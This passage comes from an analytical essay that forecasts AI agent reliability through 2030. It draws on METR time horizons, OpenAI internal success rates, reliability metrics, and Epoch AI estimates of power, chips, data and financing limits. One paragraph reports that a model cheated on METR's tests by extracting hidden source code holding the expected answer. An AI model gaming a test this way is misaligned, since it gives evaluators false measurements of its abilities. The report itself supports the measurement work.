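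Better research methods are harder to separate from these two, and some of the evidence about them concerns a later acceleration. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it found that scores on a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth of training compute was not the cause. Its best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the public version omits most of the reasoning behind that number. Because this speed-up began in October 2025, it can't explain why horizons were already growing faster in the first half of that year.

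OpenAI's own data show a smaller change. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, although the two figures cover different periods and possibly different models.

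Measurement error could account for part of the acceleration, mainly at the longest time horizons. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most tasks in the original suite took people eight hours or less. For Claude Opus 4.6, Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower, and horizons take 15 months to grow that much at the recent pace. Lee concludes that the latest acceleration may be a statistical artefact.

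Cheating makes the newest measurements even less reliable. While testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treats such runs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR considers neither end reliable. If the failure rate is constant, that range spans 1.4 nines. Even before this test, METR had warned that it could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, because only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long or longer.

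None of this explains the jump from 40 minutes to three hours between o1 and GPT-5, which lies well within the suite's range, so at least some of the acceleration is real. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning seem the most likely main causes, because both grew rapidly around the time the acceleration began and help most on the kind of task METR uses. The pace since early 2026 is much less certain.

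### Success rates on real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. A program scores the result, the instructions are complete, and no other people are involved. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that because of these features, and a small and biased sample of human testers, we can learn almost nothing about automation from the benchmark. It is still useful for comparing models over time, since every model faced similar tasks. But Witkin also quotes METR's point that very few of the tasks punish a single mistake, and this matters for reliability. An agent that deletes the wrong file in an office can't always try again, so its failure rate there could be much higher.

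OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks from its own research on their own in March and October 2026. It reports success rates at fixed task lengths, so we can calculate nines without using horizons. The last column shows how long the agents' half-life would take to double, assuming a constant failure rate.

| Human working time | Success in March | Success in October | Nines per year | Doubling time of the half-life |
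|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 0.26 | 7.6 months |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 0.22 | 7.3 months |

Both rates are a little below the central projection, but they understate the underlying improvement because nines grow slowly while a system still fails at most of its tasks. −ln(accuracy), which follows a power law in the benchmark studies, fell by a factor of 1.9 in seven months. If it fell at the same proportional rate for an already reliable system, that system would gain just under 0.5 nines a year.

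The implied doubling time of about seven and a half months is close to METR's long-run trend but twice as long as its recent one. The half-life itself differs even more from METR's figure. If a typical task in the first row takes three hours, a 46% success rate corresponds to a half-life of 2.7 hours, while METR's update put GPT-6 Astra at about a working week. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses similar data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do on real research, and that the gap is widening.

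OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, which weakens this comparison. According to the Russian report, the company warns that this selection may have changed as the models improved. If researchers began giving the agents harder tasks of the same length, success on a fixed set of tasks rose faster than the table shows. The data also cover only seven months at one company. Even so, they come from tasks that somebody needed done, and they support a pace of 0.9 or 1.0 nines a year less strongly than METR's horizons do.

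Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. These rates equal 0.68 and 0.12 nines, so the agents had not reached one nine (90%) on either kind of work by October 2026.

### Reliability apart from average success

All these measurements concern average success. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether other qualities people expect of a reliable worker improved along with it. They built agents on 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over 18 months, and ran them on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, and TauBench, which simulates customer service. They gave each task five times in different wordings, introduced faults into the tools, and asked the agents how confident they were. They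 carried out 500 benchmark runs and calculated twelve metrics, which they had fixed beforehand so that their expectation of slow progress could not influence the choice.

Accuracy improved substantially over the 18 months, but reliability improved only modestly. The three companies' models scored about the same. Scores for consistent outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again under identical conditions. Most models handled server crashes and slow responses well, but they did much worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. This suggests that testing with one careful wording underestimates the error rate for ordinary users.

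Models did worst on predictability. On one benchmark, most models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Newer models broke explicit constraints less often, but financial errors such as incorrect charges remained common. Larger models were better calibrated and more robust, but sometimes varied more from run to run.

Consistency and error rate measure different things, so a consistency score of 75% does not imply a 25% error rate. An agent that always succeeds at the same half of its tasks and always fails at the other half is perfectly consistent, with an error rate of 50%. An agent with an even chance of succeeding at every task has the same error rate but is as inconsistent as possible. A forecast of nines does not distinguish between these agents, although they differ in practice. The first is easier to use, because its owner can learn which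 tasks not to give it, while the second would gain more from repeated attempts if something could check the answers.

Slow gains in these metrics do not refute a projection of 0.29 nines a year, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the metrics so that higher accuracy would not raise them automatically. The results do cast doubt on whether each extra nine will benefit users as much as the drop in failures suggests. If an agent that fails once in 100 tasks can't tell when it is wrong, someone still has to check all 100 results to find the bad one.

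Rabanser and colleagues reject the straight-line projection that takes their scores to 100% within three years. A straight line adds the same number of percentage points each year, however few remain. If a score rises from 70% to 80% in one year, for example, the shortfall falls by a third, from 30 points to 20. Another ten points the next year would halve the shortfall, and ten more the year after would eliminate it, which would mean gaining an infinite number of nines in a single year.

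If the remaining shortfall instead shrinks by a third each year, the score after three years is 91%, and the next nine takes another 5.7 years. Rabanser and colleagues expect progress of this kind and planned a public reliability index to track it. Several years of scores would show whether the shortfall shrinks by the same proportion each year.

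## Power, chips, construction time and money as limits around 2030

The central projection assumes that training compute keeps growing fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run would grow from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to about 3 × 10³⁰ by the end of 2030. Developers may not find enough electricity, chips or money for a run that large.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) concluded that these limits would allow training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of growth at 4x a year gives the same figure, so the trend appeared able to continue until 2030. But 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about a sixteenth of what fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would require.

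| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays during training) | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

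Epoch AI assumed that a training run would last two to nine months and that one developer could get 10 to 40% of the available power or chips. It expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

### Electrical power

Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts (GW) of power. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million American homes by Epoch AI's count. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including servers, networking and cooling, so that run needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large and would need about 136 GW with the same hardware and methods. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long, which together divide the power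 needed by 24.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed run length. A 5 GW site would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is longer than the nine months Epoch AI allowed elsewhere in the study. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. In that time the same site would deliver only about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which at α = 0.25 means 0.17 fewer nines.

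Later forecasts of the power for the largest run are similar or higher. *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, gives 4 to 16 GW in 2030. It divides compute growth of 4x to 5x a year by the expected gains in energy efficiency and run length. Runs used to get 26 to 50% longer each year, but the expected growth is now only 10 to 20%, which raises the power forecast because a shorter run needs more power for the same compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* extrapolates from existing machines to a leading machine in 2030 with 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and a power demand of 9 GW. *AI in 2030* gives about 10 GW for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP.

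These forecasts are not independent, because Epoch AI contributed to all of them and they extend overlapping data. They estimate how much power developers would want if trends continued. *Scaling Intelligence* does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

Construction records give a better idea of supply. The table lists the largest site by power at several dates, using Epoch AI's data from September 2026. The power figures cover computing equipment but not cooling.

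| Date | Largest site | Power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| December 2025 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon for Anthropic, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027 (planned) | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| May 2028 (planned) | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

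Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) confirms that New Carlisle had reached about 1,037 MW by November, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. That meets the low end of the 2024 forecast for a single site four years early. The high end is still distant, since the largest site under construction that Epoch AI tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, would draw about 3 GW in total, including cooling and other overheads, which add roughly 20 to 40%.

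The plans also imply slower growth. The record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but going from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW by May 2028 would mean doubling every 17 months. Developers may still beat these plans. The largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, so some that will open in 2028 may not have broken ground yet.

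A developer that can't get enough power at one site can spread a training run over several sites. The 2024 study projected that American data centres would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with other uses taking 60 GW and leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest developer had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW.

This part of the forecast now looks too low. The 2024 calculation gave the largest developer about 10 GW in 2030, but Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. But most of that power goes to serving customers and running experiments, and it is spread over many sites.

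Communication between sites shouldn't be a serious obstacle. After each batch of training data, the sites must exchange their updates to the model. On an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre this takes at least 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. At 60 million tokens per update, the run could process about 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Link capacity is a tighter limit. A single 2024 network switch would cap a run at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but Epoch AI expected developers to install enough switches and fibre for at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at a modest cost compared with the chips.

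Power plants are cheap compared with chips. In 2024, a gas plant cost $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, depending on whether it captured its carbon emissions, while H100 chips cost about $17,000 per kilowatt of demand. Epoch AI estimated that paying for all the plants and fuel would add about 20% to hardware costs, or 40% by 2030.

The main difficulty in supplying enough power is time. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but a new transmission line in the United States takes about ten years, the wait to connect a plant to the grid averages five, and a transformer can take two years to arrive. Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating electricity on site. The United States added 25 GW of gas plants a year in the 2000s, so there is a precedent for building on the necessary scale.

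### Chips, packaging and memory

Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer can get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply must reach about 100 million. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that stock continues to triple each year, it will pass 100 million in mid-2027. If it only doubles each year, it will get there in spring 2028. Chip production therefore no longer looks like a barrier to a run of this size by 2030.

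The study identified two bottlenecks in AI chip production. One was advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a finished chip. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in late 2023 to 35,000 in late 2024, and then by 60% a year through 2026. The other was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Its makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026, and forecasts of longer-term growth ranged from 45% to 60% a year.

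From these figures, Epoch AI projected that the number of AI chips made would grow 30 to 100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster. Together, these imply that computing capacity would grow 1.9x to 2.9x a year. Actual sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, in the upper half of that range. AI chips can't be sold without packaging and memory, so the supply of both must have expanded roughly as planned.

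Memory was still scarce in 2026. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) reports the investment bank Jefferies' finding that the three remaining suppliers of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, had unprecedented power over prices. Suppliers have increased output of high-bandwidth memory, a form of DRAM, partly by making less ordinary DRAM. A memory shortage makes every AI chip more expensive, so the same budget buys less compute even while total sales keep rising.

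Basic chip manufacturing is a looser limit. Epoch AI estimated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's yearly capacity for that generation of technology. If TSMC devoted all its advanced capacity to AI until 2030, and packaging and memory kept up, the largest possible training run would be 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Phone and computer makers would have to give up their share for this to happen, but AI companies could probably outbid them.

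### Data and latency

Training a larger model efficiently also takes more text. A common rule is 20 tokens for each parameter. Putting this into the formula for compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives

compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

where D is the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the public web contains about 500 trillion tokens after removing duplicates, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ needs about 820 trillion. The web may grow by half by 2030, to 750 trillion, but much of it is of poor quality.

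Images, video and audio could double the supply of training data, or increase it far more, depending on how much a model learns from them compared with text. Epoch AI guesses that an image or a second of video is equivalent to between 2 and 290 tokens. This uncertainty is the main reason its estimate of the data limit spans more than three orders of magnitude, the widest range of any limit.

*AI in 2030* finds that developers could plausibly use up the public text before 2027, because they train on more text per parameter than the rule suggests. They increasingly rely on synthetic data, which is generated by models. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used an estimated tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of attempted solutions. In one example from the 2024 study, generating synthetic data takes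 about as much compute as training on it. This would halve the compute left for training, which would lose 0.08 of a nine at α = 0.25.

A developer short of data could still perform 2 × 10²⁹ operations by repeating old text or generating more. But those operations might improve the model less, which would lower the error exponent. The nines forecast could therefore be too high even if developers find all the power and chips they need.

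Latency is a more distant limit. A model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch has to pass through every layer of the network and back. Developers can use more chips to process larger batches, but beyond a certain size, enlarging them adds little to what the model learns, so the time each batch takes sets a minimum length for the run. Epoch AI calculated that latency would cap a nine-month run at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, at least 15 times the overall ceiling.

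### Construction time

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argue that compute growth will slow even if no resource runs out. Investors won't commit a trillion dollars at once when the returns are so uncertain. They prefer to pay for a tenfold expansion, see how well the resulting products sell, and then decide on the next one. Each round takes longer than the last because larger expansions need things that take longer to build.

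| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

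Edelman and Ho conclude that every tenfold increase in compute adds "around a year" to the lead time, but near the end they write that the true effect might be "4 months instead of 8 months". The table supports the one-year figure. Between $30 million and $300 billion, which is four tenfold increases, the lead time rises from almost nothing to four or five years. At eight months per tenfold increase, it would rise by only 2.7 years.

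By one estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and this was growing 2.2x a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030. Longer lead times would move the date to about 2035. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so adding a year for each order of magnitude would delay the cluster by less than two years. The five-year delay must come from delays that accumulate from one round of investment to the next. With that delay, the value of the compute grows only about 1.5x a year. If chip performance per dollar improves by 30 to 49% a year, computing capacity would then grow 2.0x to 2.3x a year.

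Edelman and Ho give several reasons why the slowdown might be milder. Investors might learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales. Governments could push a project through, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. xAI built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while such projects normally take one to two years. Robots and AI-assisted design might eventually speed up construction too. Edelman and Ho still expect a slowdown, because they doubt these measures would shorten lead times enough.

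So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Some construction is also ahead of the dates Edelman and Ho used. They expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI projected in September 2026 that it would reach 1.7 GW in January 2028.

These cases concern data centres, which are in the middle of the table. They provide no evidence about the last row, where a developer's growth depends on new chip factories. The argument also applies to a developer's total compute, and the compute used in training runs can grow faster than that total for a while.

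### Money

Five companies known as hyperscalers (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) lead the building of AI data centres. Until recently they could pay for it out of their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to their accounts from spring 2023 to early 2026 and found that cash flow was growing 23% a year, while capital expenditure (capex), their spending on buildings and equipment, was growing 70%. On those trends, capex overtakes cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. The date shifts by a quarter either way depending on when the fit starts.

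By early 2026, Oracle was already spending more than its cash flow and Amazon was about to. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's cash flow after capex fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. On current trends, Alphabet's spending would exceed its cash flow in early 2027 and Microsoft's in the second half of 2028.

Crossing this line forces the companies to use savings or outside money, though it doesn't make them unprofitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its working life. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that by June the five companies had raised $255 billion from new shares and bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025. FactSet (2026) reports that they are also leasing on a large scale.

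Spending must rise quickly to keep compute on trend. Epoch AI expects AI capex to reach perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow 4x a year only if capex more than doubles every year. If chips improve by 30 to 49% a year, capex must grow 2.7x to 3.1x a year, reaching $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030. That is around a fifth of the world's current output, and Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

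Analysts' average forecast is that hyperscalers' capital expenditure will rise to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then level off, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The table shows how the world's stock of AI chips would grow in that case, assuming that chip purchases follow this spending and no chips are retired.

| Year | Hyperscaler capex | Stock growth if chips improve 30% a year | Stock growth if chips improve 49% a year |
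|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.6x | 2.9x |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.1x | 2.4x |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.8x | 1.9x |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.5x | 1.7x |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.5x | 1.6x |

If spending stayed level, the world would still have 440 to 720 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, several times the 100 million that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs. But growth would slow to less than 2x a year from 2028. Forecasts several years ahead deserve little weight, since The Next Web reports that analysts' forecast for 2026 alone rose from $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July.

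AI developers also have to persuade lenders that they can pay for the chips they rent. Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan: $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips, and $15.2 billion for five data centres with a combined capacity of 1.43 GW.

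Anthropic did not borrow this money itself. Investors fund the chips by lending to a company that exists only for this deal. That company buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the loan. Broadcom, which benefits commercially from each deployment, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Google gives a similar guarantee on the rent for the data centres.

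Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic's case supports this for sums in the tens of billions of dollars. Lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, and some lent without a guarantee. But most relied on guarantees from Broadcom or Google, and a guarantor can back only a limited number of deals. The same partners want to finance more than 20 GW of equipment by 2028, which would cost up to about $690 billion at the price of the first deal.

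At the price of this deal, a 9 GW machine would cost more than the $200 billion projected for 2030. If the debt covered the full price, 9 GW of equipment would cost roughly $310 billion, and the buildings nearly $100 billion more. But equipment should get cheaper per watt, because in Epoch AI's 2024 study, chip performance per dollar was doubling every two years and performance per watt only every three years. If those trends hold, 9 GW of equipment bought in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, in line with the projection.

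### Which limit comes first

Epoch AI's publications emphasise different limits, partly because they address different questions. In the 2024 study, power is the first limit and chips the second. *AI in 2030* calls investment the largest uncertainty. Edelman and Ho emphasise cautious investors and slow construction, while the Anthropic case study gives financing less weight. Anthropic's loans show that money was available in 2026, but it could still run short in 2029, when the sums would be many times larger.

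Power at a single site will probably be the first limit developers meet. The largest site under construction would draw about 3 GW in 2028, while forecasts for the largest training run in 2030 start at 4 GW and mostly lie between 6 and 10 GW. Unless someone builds a much larger site within two years of starting, the biggest runs will have to span several sites. The engineering problems this creates have known solutions, so it should make runs harder to organise rather than stop them from growing.

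Across the industry, money and power would limit AI capacity to about the same level. The analysts' forecasts total $5.4 trillion of capex from 2026 to 2030. Anthropic's equipment and buildings cost about $45 billion per gigawatt, so that sum would buy 120 GW at the same price, or somewhat more if equipment gets cheaper per watt. *Scaling Intelligence* describes more than 100 GW of AI capacity worldwide by 2030 as plausible. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5 to 10% of that capacity, a share that a leading developer could well control.

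Money seems more likely than power or chips to cause a lasting slowdown. Utilities and chipmakers can expand if customers pay them several years in advance, as customers have since 2024, but capex can't keep growing 70% a year for long while cash flow grows 23%. This suggests slower growth from about 2028, unless AI revenue rises fast enough to close the gap. Power and memory shortages would bring the slowdown forward by raising prices.

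### The compute budget to 2030 in nines

The increase from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is a factor of 400, or 2.6 orders of magnitude. Multiplying 2.6 by the error exponent gives the nines that physical compute can add before it reaches the ceiling. The table shows the same calculation for lower and higher ceilings.

| Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Basis | Increase over Grok 4 | α = 0.12 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.45 |
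|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1 GW at one site | 20x | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10²⁹ | *AI in 2030* | 200x | 0.28 | 0.58 | 1.04 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 2024 study, all limits | 400x | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| 9 × 10²⁹ | Chips alone, middle estimate | 1,800x | 0.39 | 0.81 | 1.46 |
| 2 × 10³⁰ | 45 GW across sites | 4,000x | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.62 |

At the 2024 ceiling of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, compute adds between 0.3 and 1.2 nines, and only the high exponent adds a full nine. A task that Grok 4 failed 10% of the time would have an error rate of 4.9% with the low exponent, 2.2% with the middle one and 0.7% with the high one. The ceiling matters less than the exponent. Raising the ceiling tenfold, to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, adds a quarter of a nine at α = 0.25, while raising α from 0.25 to 0.45 at the same ceiling adds half a nine.

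These figures exclude gains from better algorithms, although the high exponent may already include some of them. If algorithmic progress continued at 3x a year until the end of 2030, it would add another 0.65 nines at α = 0.25, as much as all the physical compute adds.

Developers may already have used some of the room for growth. If the largest training run has grown 5x a year since Grok 4, it reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in autumn 2026. A further 50-fold increase would reach the 2024 ceiling and add 0.42 of a nine in the middle case. Training compute would reach that ceiling in spring 2029 if it kept growing 5x a year, or at the end of 2030 if it grew 3x a year from Grok 4 onwards.

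## What slower compute growth does to the pace of nines

If training compute grows more slowly, each new model improves less on the one before. Developers would probably also have less compute for experiments, so they might find better algorithms more slowly. The formula for nines per year captures the direct loss. The loss from slower algorithmic progress is harder to estimate but could be two thirds as large as the direct loss.

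With α = 0.25, if compute growth falls from 5x to 2x a year while algorithms keep improving 3x a year, the pace of nines falls to 66% of the central projection. If algorithmic progress also slows, in proportion to the slowdown in compute growth, the pace falls to 43%.

### How algorithmic progress depends on compute

Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Their model has two equations. One makes the time horizon H a function of effective compute:

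H = F(M × C)

Here C is training compute, M is the accumulated gain from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The other equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

growth rate of M ∝ X^p / M^q

where X is the compute used for experiments. The exponent p sets how much faster discoveries come when developers run more experiments. The exponent q sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. The better the algorithms already are, the more experiments the next improvement takes.

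Suppose experiments grow by the same factor every year. Algorithmic progress then settles at the rate at which X^p and M^q grow equally fast, because only then does their ratio stay constant. At that rate,

yearly factor for M = (yearly factor for X)^(p/q)

For example, if experiments grow 5x a year and p/q is 0.68, algorithms improve 3x a year, as in the central projection. If experiments grow only 2x a year, algorithms improve 1.6x a year. If experiments stop growing, algorithms still improve, but more and more slowly.

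The last step combines the two equations. Let γ be the elasticity of the horizon, so that 1% more effective compute makes the horizon γ% longer. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, then

growth rate of H = γ × (1 + p/q) × growth rate of R&D compute

These are exponential growth rates, so if R&D compute takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too.

The result requires γ to be constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is because horizons and R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, a change in γ would have changed the growth rate of horizons. If γ is constant, F is also a power law, like the relation between errors and compute.

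For OpenAI, they estimated R&D compute over time from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's spending data. This compute rose at nearly the same rate as the horizon, which makes γ × (1 + p/q) about 1. With their estimate of 0.454 for γ, p/q would be about 1.2, above the separate estimate of 0.95 they cite for OpenAI and well above the 0.68 that fits the central projection. The exact value matters little here, because any constant p/q gives the same proportional slowdown.

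Algorithmic progress also takes time to settle at its new rate. If doubling the experiments doubles the rate of discovery (p = 1), the gap to the new rate halves roughly every 5 months when experiments grow 5x a year, and every 12 months when they grow 2x. A slowdown in compute growth would therefore take a year or two to have its full effect on algorithmic progress.

### Researchers as well as chips

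The main version of the model treats compute as the only input to algorithmic research. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, with a weight of about two thirds to one third for experiments. OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6x a year. If hiring continued at that rate while the growth rate of compute halved, horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

Faster hiring would further soften the slowdown in nines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite estimates that staff at frontier developers grew 2x to 3x a year between 2023 and 2025. If staff grow 2.5x a year, and compute grew 5x a year before its slowdown, the loss in the same calculation falls to 39%. But the same investors pay for chips and salaries, so hiring might well slow along with compute. If both slow equally, the pace of nines again falls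 in strict proportion to compute growth.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

The model predicts that if algorithms stay the same, the horizon rises in a straight line against training compute on logarithmic axes. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

The 30 data points span about four orders of magnitude of compute. A slope shared by both families explained 90.6% of the variation, but the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

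One possible reason, they suggest, is that Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to parameters changed with size. That ratio probably varied less in the models behind METR's trend. To adjust for this, they used a published scaling law to calculate the least compute that could have produced each model's loss. With these figures, the shared slope explained 94.9% of the variation, and the elasticity was 0.454.

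Most of the horizons in this test are indirect estimates, made with a method from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). The method assumes that a model's success rate falls with task length at the average steepness METR had found, then finds the horizon that would produce the model's overall benchmark score. METR warns that the errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. This is a particular concern for the smallest models, which can do only very short tasks. The Llama family was also measured directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than usual.

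The test also compares only models that a developer trained with the same algorithms, so it provides evidence about γ but not about whether algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. That dependence accounts for the difference between a pace of 66% and one of 43%.

### Forecasts from OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues forecast horizons using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported in the press. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate, and that compute per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

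If the historical trend continued, AI agents would succeed at 50% of one-month tasks in 2029. Slower compute growth would delay this to 2033. It would delay 80% success on one-month tasks by seven years, because agents reach 80% on tasks of a given length later than they reach 50%, so more of the progress they need falls in the years of slow growth.

Diminishing returns would make the delays longer than in the main forecast. Another variant of the forecast, in which γ falls as compute grows, fits the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation. In that variant, a one-week horizon at 50% success comes seven years late, compared with two years late in the main forecast. Every milestone needs more compute when returns diminish, so a slowdown has longer to take effect.

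GPT-6 Astra reached the nearest of these milestones early, with a horizon of about 40 hours in September 2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's three hours in August 2025, it would have reached 40 hours in October 2027. At four months per doubling, it would reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

The absolute dates are therefore doubtful, and Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* likewise advises against extending the trend much beyond one working month. The more useful result is that a slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones.

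### The slowdown in nines

The proportional result also holds for nines if the error rate on a fixed task falls as a constant power of the horizon. Halving the horizon's growth rate then halves the nines gained each year. The table compares the case where algorithms improve 3x a year regardless of compute growth with the case where their improvement slows in proportion to it. It uses α = 0.25 and gives years per nine in brackets.

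| Compute growth | Nines per year, algorithms stay at 3x | Nines per year, algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 0.29 (3.4) | 0.29 (3.4) |
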